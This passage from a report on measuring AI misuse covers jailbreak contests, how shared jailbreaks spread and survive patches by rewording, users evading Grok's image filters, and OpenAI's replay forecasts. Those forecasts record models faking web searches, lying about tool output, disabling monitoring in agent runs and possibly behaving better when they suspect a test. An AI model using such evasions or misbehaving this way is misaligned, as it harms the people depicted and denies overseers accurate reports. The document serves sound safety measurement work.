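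The type of attacker also matters. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for the same model in tests of coding agents, where an automated adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. These figures don't contradict the contest's 0.5%, which comes from different tasks, a stricter definition of success and participants of all abilities. Some of the coding tasks, too, seem to have resisted almost every attempt, since the attacker would have succeeded about 99% of the time with a hundred attempts if all the tasks had been equally difficult.

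The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the second contest, participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it seemed to have worked. About 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions succeeded, four times the rate for all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues report the lower rate, which is better for estimating what share of a stream of attacks would succeed, because the higher rate mostly reflects how well participants could recognise their own successes.

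The number of successful attacks against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with a few jumps when someone probably found a method that worked in many scenarios. Participants showed no sign of running out of successful attacks during the contest. However, many of these attacks were variations on one idea, so the steady growth doesn't show that every model has an unlimited number of separate weaknesses.

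### Which attacks carried over

Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who practises on a weak model may therefore learn little about how to break a strong one, while attacks that break a strong model tend to work on others too.

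Zou and colleagues saw the same pattern in the first contest, and also found that models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. Attacks on a competitor's model, or on a developer's own previous one, can therefore give the developer early warning. The attacks that Zhang and colleagues had tuned against one small open model also worked unchanged on two others, with average success rates between 84% and 95%.

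Many successful attacks did not work again when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model. This is partly because of randomness in the model's choice of words, as in the earlier example of people sharing a lucky prompt. Attacks on the more resistant models worked again at least half the time, so most of those attacks had found a real weakness.

One person can find a weakness that affects many models. The largest group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and a single participant wrote all of them. Three of the next four groups also came from one person each.

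### Hidden names and easy targets

Contests can suffer from adverse selection among their participants. If participants know which model is weakest, they can win more prizes by attacking it, and models with many skilled attackers will look worse than models that people ignore. To prevent this, the organisers of the second contest hid the models' names. Each participant saw a different set of random names in alphabetical order, so chance determined which model was at the top of the list. Most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher success rates.

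Participants can still notice which target is easier to attack when the models' names are hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant model, received about 19,600 attempts, compared with 12,000 for Opus 4.5. The average success rate for these two models was about 5.5%, but it would have been 4.5% if both had received the same number of attempts. Some participants may have moved to the easier target, although a few very persistent people could also have produced the difference.

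Timing can also distort a comparison in another way, as the first contest shows. OpenAI's o3 joined late, when participants had already learned what worked on other models, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. A newly released model is in the same position, because its first attackers already know what broke earlier models.

Hiding the models' names makes the comparison between them fairer, but it also makes the contest less realistic. In real use, people know which model they are talking to and can switch to the one with the worst reputation, so the harm may depend more on the weakest model available than on the average one.

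### A weakness in a superhuman Go program

In experiments with language models, someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful or an attack has succeeded, whereas in the board game Go the rules decide who wins. The best Go programs are also far stronger than any human, which is a reason to expect them to have few serious weaknesses.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, but it played Go poorly enough that human amateurs could beat it easily.

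The opponent let KataGo surround a group of the opponent's stones, then surrounded the ring KataGo had formed. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Such positions rarely come up in normal games, so KataGo's record against ordinary opponents, human or machine, did not reveal the problem. This is an extreme form of the earlier file-format example, since the opponent can steer almost every game towards the failure.

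Finding the method required a computer, but a strong amateur on the research team learned it by studying the attacking program's games and then used it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help. The difficulty of finding a weak spot can therefore be a poor guide to how many people will be able to exploit it. The attacking program also beat other leading Go programs that it had never trained against, though much less often than it beat KataGo.

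KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One trained KataGo repeatedly against new attackers, and the other replaced its neural network with a different type. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

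Most of the reliable new attacks again worked by surrounding a ring of stones. The defended programs had learned to handle the versions they had seen without learning to judge such rings correctly in general. This is discouraging for AI developers because Go is a favourable case. A win is easy to define, the board is small, and KataGo can play as many practice games as its developers can pay for. A chatbot must handle a much wider range of inputs, and its developers often can't say exactly which answers should count as failures.

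## What happens to real traffic once a weakness is known

How much traffic moves to a weakness once someone has found it depends on how many people hear about it and how long it keeps working. Researchers have studied this by collecting jailbreaks that people share online and reading cybercrime forums. In January 2026 they could also count the images a chatbot was posting in public.

### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

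In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts dating from December 2022 to December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly from tags, which users apply loosely. When Piet and colleagues relabelled 2,674 supposed jailbreaks from the same collection, they counted only 938 as universal. Many of the rest were role-playing stories written for a single purpose.

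The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. Almost four in five of them shared only one jailbreak, but 28 kept revising and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active account shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and moved quickly to new models.

Shen and colleagues grouped similarly worded jailbreaks into 131 clusters, which they call communities. About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters lasted 42 days and involved two accounts, while the 11 larger ones lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts. The researchers suspect that the jailbreaks in the larger clusters spread because they worked.

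To test this, they took five prompts from each large cluster and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's models were not supposed to answer under its rules. GPT-3.5 answered 69% of the time on average and almost always with the best prompt. But it answered 41% of the time without any jailbreak, partly because the questions included requests for legal and financial advice. Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days.

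After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the tested prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate of those prompts rose from 48% to 86%. The update had mostly blocked the published wording, so a test with the original prompts would have made the new version look much safer than it was.

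New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One cluster of prompts took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Discord users of these prompts had asked one another not to post them publicly, to avoid detection.

A developer who builds a test set from public websites will therefore get many jailbreaks late. If the developer updates the set once a month, the average delay grows from 23 days to more than five weeks. This average excludes jailbreaks that never reach a website. Shen and colleagues saw only part of what people shared privately, because they found their six Discord servers through a public directory.

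The jailbreaks missing from test sets built from public pages are likely to be the ones that still work. Suppose people know ten jailbreaks for a model, eight of them public. If the developer has blocked those eight, a public test set will give a success rate of zero, even if the two private ones work every time. Developers can try to buy private jailbreaks through bounties, but some people who know them will prefer to keep using them.

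### Votes as a substitute for traffic

Outsiders can't see how often people use each jailbreak, so Piet and colleagues estimated it from votes on the website JailbreakChat. They used 188 archived copies of the site to follow the votes for 76 universal jailbreaks during 2023. They simulated ten uses a day by two kinds of user. Novices pick a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). Experienced users follow trends, so they pick one with a probability proportional to how fast its net votes are growing.

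For example, an old jailbreak might have 900 net votes and no new ones, while a new jailbreak has 100 and is gaining 50 a day. A novice picks the new one 10% of the time, and an experienced user always picks it. With equal numbers of novices and experienced users, the new jailbreak has a tenth of the votes but accounts for 55% of use.

These guesses about behaviour are plausible, but nobody has checked them against a chatbot's real traffic. Shen and colleagues also report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, so later votes may have gone mostly to old jailbreaks. Real jailbreaks may have changed faster than the simulated ones.

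Piet and colleagues combined the simulated uses with jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection and harmless prompts from real conversations. A detector they never updated missed more jailbreaks as the months went by, but it still caught 95.8% overall, at a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Retraining every week raised the share of jailbreaks caught to 99.7%.

The weekly retraining needed no new human labels. Each week, the latest detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next detector on those labels. This worked as well as retraining on the true labels, because new jailbreaks resembled old ones closely enough for the detector to recognise most of them.

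The retrained detector did worse when people had labelled only the first week of data instead of the first month. It then missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% when it had true labels, even though the researchers allowed it three times as many false alarms. Unfamiliar attacks were a larger problem. Two automated methods produced jailbreaks unlike any in the training data, and the detector caught only 10% and 14% of those that led to harmful answers.

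For such attacks, Piet and colleagues propose a second check. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, another model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it came with. The system then tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and raises an alarm if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm. This caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. Because the check starts only after a harmful answer, it may come too late for the first user, but it could stop a jailbreak before many others copy it.

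### Cybercrime forums since 2024

Cybercrime forums have changed since Shen and colleagues collected their data. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied 97,895 AI-related threads from November 2022 to December 2025, and later added data up to July 2026. They used software to sort the threads by topic and read several thousand themselves.

In 2023, forum users were very interested in chatbots that sellers advertised as having no safeguards. Discussion of these chatbots has declined since early 2024, and Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that the products had helped beginners. Users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models instead. From late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week. By 2026 the methods had become more elaborate. Some users moved to open models on their own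 computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because no developer can update the model. These models were slower and less capable.

A jailbreak can do much less harm if it stops working sooner. If people use one 1,000 times a day, it produces 200,000 harmful answers in 200 days but 5,000 in five days. Static attack sets also go out of date sooner when jailbreaks stop working quickly, perhaps within a month.

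The difference between the 69% success rate in Shen and colleagues' test and the 1.3% to 2.8% that *PrompTrend* reported for different platforms in 2025 is not a reliable measure of progress. Shen and colleagues tested prompts from the most widespread clusters, on questions that the model often answered even without those prompts. *PrompTrend* averaged over all 198 attacks in its collection, whether or not they had become popular, and used nine commercial models.

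Paid services can spread a jailbreak to people who would never look for one. Hughes and colleagues describe a study by Lin and colleagues of 212 services that sold access to jailbroken models in 2023. All of them relied on eight underlying services, with an average of more than 26 sellers for each. One weakness can therefore supply many sellers, and a developer who fixes it may cut off many of them at once.

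Forum posts are indirect evidence of what people do. Hughes and colleagues argue that if jailbroken models were making many people better at cybercrime, sellers would advertise it, but they acknowledge that the most successful users have little reason to post. Their conclusions apply only to the ordinary cybercrime underground, since they did not study government hackers or organised crime groups.

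One proposal is to use the price of services selling sexualised fake images as a rough measure of how well mainstream safeguards work. If safeguards are effective, people have to pay someone who can get around them. At the end of 2025, many people no longer had to pay, because a chatbot on a major social network was making such images on request.

### Millions of images in nine days

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Users of X can reply to a photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok's account posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to sexualise photos of real people, mostly women.

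In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images Grok's account posted on X, with help from a company that collects posts there. The account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on that date. The daily average rose by a factor of 14, from about 34,600 to 489,000.

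To estimate how many of the images were sexualised, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content. The reporters checked a selection by hand and concluded that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used a broader definition and a random sample of 20,000 images. It counted any image of a man, woman or child in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of them met this definition, which scales up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images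 Per Hour* (2026) reported a third count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

| Count | Period | What counted | Share of images | Images per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 200,000 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 273,000 |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | Not given | 161,000 |

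The Center's sample of 20,000 gives its total a sampling error of about 30,000 images either way. Grading errors could matter much more, because the Center used AI to help classify the images. If its method caught every sexualised image but also wrongly marked one in ten of the others as sexualised, the true share would be 61% and the true total about 180,000 lower.

The sampling error is larger for rarer images. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of more than 23,000. The 95% range from sampling error alone is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

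Under these definitions, both totals include pictures that the person shown may have agreed to, such as a user's own photo in swimwear, so they are not counts of abuse victims. They also can't be read as safety-test failure rates, because the researchers divided by the number of images Grok posted, not by the number of requests it received. If Grok refused half of all requests and 65% of the images it posted were sexualised, only 32.5% of requests led to a sexualised image.

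### What the restrictions changed

X's first restriction, on 8 or 9 January, limited image creation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European research group AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before this change and virtually all of them afterwards. If these users had kept making images at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 78%.

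Lawmakers and victims called the restriction on Grok's image generation insulting and ineffective (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). TechSpot notes that the restriction applied only to public replies, so free users could still edit images elsewhere on X and in Grok's separate app.

On 14 January, X announced that it would block everyone from using Grok's account to put real people into revealing clothing. AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in 53% of images from 25 December to 1 January, but in fewer than 10% of those from 13 and 14 January. Much of the drop came on or before the day of the announcement. X may have introduced some of the blocks earlier, or the remaining subscribers may have wanted different images.

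Some users found ways around the new blocks. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website continued to produce sexual images in private, and AI Forensics found much more explicit content there than on X. As with payment fraud, measuring only the route a company has restricted can overstate the improvement. None of these studies measured whether the total across X, the app and the website fell.

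Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied what remained on X from 19 February to 27 March. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok and could analyse 50,041 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. That is 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations, or 2.94% excluding cases in which users presented themselves as the person pictured.

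The drop from 53% to 3% overstates the improvement, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition. Their 3% may also be too low. They tested the model on 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations, and their results imply that it missed about one request for a sexualised image among the unflagged ones. If it missed a request in one of every hundred of the roughly 47,400 unflagged conversations, there would be about 470 more cases, and the rate would be about 4%. A single miss is weak evidence, so the true number could be far lower or higher.

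By this time, a small group of users accounted for most of the confirmed cases. Fontana and colleagues traced the cases to 839 users, and the 170 with more than one case accounted for 56% of the total. Nine users accounted for 20%, or about 34 cases each. Without the cases from those nine, the same model would have had a rate of about 2.4% instead of 3.05%.

Many requests looked harmless without the photo they referred to, so a text-only filter would have missed them. Fontana and colleagues summarise a separate audit of 43 incidents, in which Lefkowitz found that users had switched to substitute words to evade the safeguards.

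### Promotion, policy and the missing comparison

During the surge, users coached each other on how to word their requests, as the Guardian described in a sample of about 500 posts. Nearly three quarters of the posts asked for images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Because Grok answered in public, everyone who saw a result also learned that the request had worked. In 2023, a jailbreak took 23 days on average to reach a website, but people on X could copy a successful request within minutes.

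Other events probably drew some people to Grok at the same time. X presented users with a new photo-editing feature on 29 December, according to The Independent. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini with his large following. News coverage brought more people. The image counts can't separate these causes from the spread of knowledge about what Grok would do.

The number of sexualised images rose sharply. Even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised, the 1.8 million sexualised images in the next nine days would be almost six times as many. The real increase was probably larger, but we can't calculate it without knowing how many of the earlier images were sexualised.

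If half the earlier images were already sexualised, the share hardly changed, and the harm grew because people made 14 times as many images. The covariance identity would not capture that growth, because it compares rates and not volumes. If only 1% of the earlier images were sexualised, the share rose at least 41-fold, and strategic selection probably explains much of the increase. AI Forensics' figure of 53% isn't enough to show which case is closer to the truth. Six of the eight days in its sample came before Musk's post, but if the sample followed the volume of traffic, most of the images could have come from the last two days.

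The surge is also only weak evidence that ordinary safety tests overlook dangerous behaviour. AI Forensics found that Grok followed simple, direct requests, so users did not have to get around any safeguard. xAI had offered a mode for adult content on Grok's own website since August 2025. If Grok agreed to even half of such requests, a tester who tried five would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one succeed. xAI may not have run such a test, or may have known the result and released the feature anyway. Either way, the main problem was what the company chose to allow rather than a flaw that was hard to find.

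None of these studies cites a failure rate that xAI measured before release, so they can't show how much a pre-release test result would have differed from the failure rate in use. To find out, researchers would need to take random samples of requests from before and after 29 December, including those Grok refused, and grade them all by the same definition. Fontana and colleagues asked X for research access to study Grok's risks in late 2025, and X turned them down.

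## Forecasts from replayed conversations, checked after release

OpenAI has published the before-and-after comparison for ChatGPT that is missing for Grok. In June 2026 it described deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how often the model will misbehave. OpenAI then checks the forecast against live traffic.

### From old conversations to a forecast

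Williams and colleagues, who developed the method at OpenAI, work in five steps:

1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Grade the replies for every known kind, and freeze the resulting rates as a forecast.
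5. After release, grade live conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

GPT-5.2 produced hateful content in about 18 of every 100,000 replies to users. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's old conversations, it produced hateful content in 25 of every 100,000 replies, and this rate became the forecast. After GPT-5.4's release, the actual rate was 39 per 100,000. The forecast correctly predicted an increase but was too low by a factor of about 1.6.

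The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories it tracks, eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. A language model did the grading.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts and hypotheses on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, weeks after the release but a day before they first looked at the results.

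### Large changes, small changes and one large miss

The study mainly compares deployment simulation with the difficult prompts in OpenAI's system cards, which come from conversations that earlier models handled badly. These prompts cover only harmful content. In 13 cases, the live rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted seven (54%).

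Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were ties. Every model passed every prompt about extremism, so the test predicted no change, but the live rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Without those three cases, the simulation predicted nine out of ten changes correctly and the difficult prompts seven out of ten. The ties are a weakness of the difficult prompts, but the prompts did better when the models' results differed.

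Deployment simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times as large. Williams and colleagues got comparable forecasts from the difficult prompts by fitting a line through the scores and live rates of three earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt about non-violent crime, so the line forecast 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the live rate was 11.4.

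The simulation was more accurate in six of the nine categories that both methods cover. The difference is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmed because they corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the results. With the forecasts from before the release, the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

The simulation did not beat the simple assumption that each rate stays where it was with the previous model, so the first registered hypothesis failed. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did very well on lies about tools, forecasting 198 per 100,000 when the live rate was 207 and the previous rate was 65, but two misses outweighed this. One was on fabricated facts, where it forecast 127 and the live rate was 322, much closer to the previous rate of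 268.

The other miss, the largest of all, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast of no change would have been 11.0.

The simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will have them.

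### Simulator error and changed traffic

A forecast can miss because the simulator differs from the real service or because users send different requests after release. To separate the two errors, Williams and colleagues took conversations from GPT-5.4's live use and replayed them with the same model. Suppose the model misbehaves in 10 of 100,000 replies when it continues conversations from before release, in 12 when it continues those from after release, and in 30 in live use. The change in requests then accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the simulator for a factor of 2.5, which multiply to the full error of 3. The two errors can also partly cancel, if one makes the forecast too high and the other makes it too low.

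Most of the largest errors came from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the simulator must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it.

Traffic changed, and in the typical category the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than between models. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that using only the most recent conversations would probably improve the forecasts.

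OpenAI's later forecasts have been harder to check. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. By the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with live rates. It did replay GPT-5.5's own conversations using the same model, and found a median error of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tests the simulator, but doesn't show how users respond to a new model.

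### Whether this counts against strategic selection

When the same model replays old and new conversations in the same simulator, only the traffic differs. Comparing the failure rates therefore measures the effect of the covariance between traffic weights and failures, with the old conversations as the test distribution. That effect was a factor of 15 in the running example of the obscure file format, but at most about 2.5 in any of the 20 categories here. This is good evidence that an ordinary upgrade of a popular chatbot need not sharply raise its average failure rates.

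But in many of these categories, nobody has a reason to seek out failures. Users don't want the model to fabricate facts or claim to be working in the background, so they won't look for requests that make it do so. Strategic selection is plausible mainly for harmful content.

The study also leaves out much of the traffic where deliberate misuse would be most likely. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. People planning serious misuse have good reason to choose a temporary chat or keep their data out of training, and automated attacks would normally go through the API. Because it excluded attachments, the study would also miss requests like those made to Grok, many of which looked harmless without the photo.

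The average rate for a category can change little even when one small part of it grows sharply. GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 replies. If one jailbreak accounted for 0.1 of those 15.9 and its use grew tenfold, the rate would rise to 16.8, an increase of only 6%. If the jailbreak concerned explosives and the other cases were vague threats, the harm could grow much faster than the rate.

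Timing also affects the comparison. The live conversations came from the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release, while in 2023 jailbreaks took an average of 23 days to reach public websites. The replayed conversations came from people who had already had time to learn about GPT-5.2. If equally many people were looking for weak spots in both periods, their effect cancels out when the two rates are compared. The replayed conversations also include attempts to exploit GPT-5.2's weak spots. GPT-5.4 may have fixed those and introduced others that nobody had yet looked for.

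A replay covers only one reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That result concerns average rates and may not hold for the few users who rewrite a request until it works. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

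### Coding agents

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. OpenAI therefore gives a second model access to a copy of the original code and has it simulate the responses of the agent's tools. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

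Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra may therefore have behaved better in the simulations than it would in real work. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. But models don't always write down that they suspect a test, so this check can't rule out the problem. In ordinary chat the difference was much smaller. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. It classified nearly all conversations from conventional evaluations as tests.

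### The same method with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead tried WildChat, the public collection in which users sent refused requests again. They had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, which date from April 2023 to May 2024, and compared the failure rates with those in live traffic.

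According to Williams and colleagues, the average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations, and the range containing 95% of the WildChat forecasts extends to a factor of about 11. In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. People rarely used chatbots as agents when WildChat was collected, so it contains few conversations in which such failures could occur.

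Replaying WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the rate in live use, even though the behaviour did not exist when people wrote those messages. Old conversations can expose a new model's new behaviours if familiar requests trigger them.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often another model found fault with their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also appear in a published comparison based on Petri, a tool that stages long adversarial scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Models with fewer everyday failures may also behave better under pressure, or Petri's average scores may mostly reflect everyday failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. If the second is, averaging the results of an adversarial test can turn it into a measure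 of ordinary behaviour.

### Average rates and worst cases

A representative sample of prompts estimates the average over ordinary traffic of *f*, the failure probability in the covariance identity. A set of difficult prompts estimates the average of *f* over inputs that someone chose because earlier models failed on them, so a model can improve on one average and get worse on the other.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results on difficult prompts differed from those in OpenAI's simulation of ordinary traffic. Its failure rate on difficult prompts about sexual content was 5.2%, slightly below GPT-5.5's 5.6%, but in the simulation, disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. On difficult prompts about gore, failures rose from 20% to 29%, but the simulation showed no significant change. The gore percentages are consistent with a set of only 65 prompts, so the rise may amount to six replies.

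An average failure rate can also make the model that is easier to exploit look safer. Suppose model A fails at random on 0.01% of requests of every type. Model B fails on every request of one type, which makes up 0.005% of requests, and on no others. B would look twice as safe as A on a representative test. If users learn about B's weakness and that type grows to 1% of requests, B's failure rate rises to 1%, while A's stays at 0.01% however users change their requests.

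Difficult prompts don't measure the worst case either. Like a static attack set, they come from the weaknesses of earlier models, so a developer still has to search for failures in the new one. OpenAI describes deployment simulation as a complement to such testing, and says the rarest behaviour it could measure occurs in about one in 200,000 messages.

### Oversampling risky conversations

For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling. The developer sorts conversations into groups and replays a larger share of the groups where failure seems likely. It then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling, as with Stripe's randomly released payments.

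Suppose a developer has a million conversations but can replay only 10,000. A classifier flags 10,000 of the million as risky, and the developer replays 5,000 flagged conversations and 5,000 unflagged ones.

| Group | Conversations | Replayed | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| All others | 990,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 198 | 0 |

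The estimate is 200 failures per million conversations. Without the weights, the developer would report a failure rate of 1% (100 failures in 10,000 replays), 50 times too high. A uniform sample of 10,000 would have included only about 100 risky conversations and yielded about two failures, too few to distinguish a rate of 24 per million from one of 720 per million.

The gain in precision is limited to the conversations the classifier flagged. The 95% range for the flagged group is about 160 to 240 failures. For the unflagged group, finding no failures in 5,000 replays rules out only totals above about 590. A uniform sample with no failures in that group would have ruled out totals above 300, because it would have included nearly twice as many of these conversations. A single failure in the unflagged group would add 198 to the estimate and almost double it. If the classifier misses the same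 attacks as the model's other safeguards, the estimate could be precise but much too low.

Stratified sampling with a good classifier can find much rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a uniform sample of one million. If the classifier narrows ten million conversations down to the riskiest 1%, and the failure is among them, the developer can find it by replaying all 100,000.

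Replaying a conversation once may still miss the failure, because the model's reply is partly random. If the harmful reply has a one-in-10,000 chance, a single replay will almost never produce it. For the few conversations that matter most, a developer could estimate that chance with Angell and colleagues' steered sampling. The developer could then use Jones and colleagues' extreme-value forecasts to extend the results to a larger volume of similar traffic.

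None of these methods can estimate failures from uses that nobody has tried, because reweighting the recorded conversations can't account for ones that aren't there. For example, if a new model is the first that can operate a laboratory robot, old conversations contain no requests to misuse one. Testers can write such requests themselves to learn whether the model complies, but they can't forecast the failure rate from the results, because it also depends on how many people will think to make the same requests.

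## Measuring the attacker's effort and the severity of a breach

The number of people who exploit a weakness depends partly on how much work it takes to find. Skilled attackers have broken nearly every chatbot they have tried, so testers can often learn more by measuring the work an attack took than by recording whether it succeeded. A developer who can't prevent every breach can still make breaches harder and limit the damage from each one.

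### Effort in place of time

Engineers often describe a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed a similar measure for security, based on the attacker's effort. Time alone is unsuitable because a badly protected system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Effort combines money, hours, skill and experience, including practice on other systems.

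If *E* is the effort that the next breach requires, the security of the system is

*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*),

the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort *e*. In the simplest case, each hour of attack has the same chance of success however many hours have already failed. Then *R*(*e*) = exp(−*e*/*m*), where *m* is the mean effort to breach. A system with a mean of 40 hours withstands a 10-hour attack 78% of the time and a 100-hour attack 8% of the time.

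This measure describes how well a system resists a given amount of effort, but not how much effort attackers will make in a year. An owner who wants to know the chance of a breach next year needs both. The attackers' total effort is harder to estimate because it depends on who they are and what they hope to gain.

Littlewood and colleagues themselves raise several objections to the simple formula. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so their chance of success per hour may fall over time, but they also learn about the system, which may raise it. These effects might cancel out, but only experiments could show whether they do. The formula also treats a thousand people who each try for an hour as equivalent to one person who tries for a thousand hours, which is doubtful if all thousand start with the same few ideas.

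Failed attempts can have value too. Someone who has ruled out 900 of 1,000 possible passwords can sell the list, and the buyer will need about 50 attempts on average instead of 500. After one attack succeeds, many more may follow with little effort, so Littlewood and colleagues count only the first breach through each vulnerability. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) followed up with two experiments on how to measure effort and reward in practice.

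### Hours to a universal jailbreak

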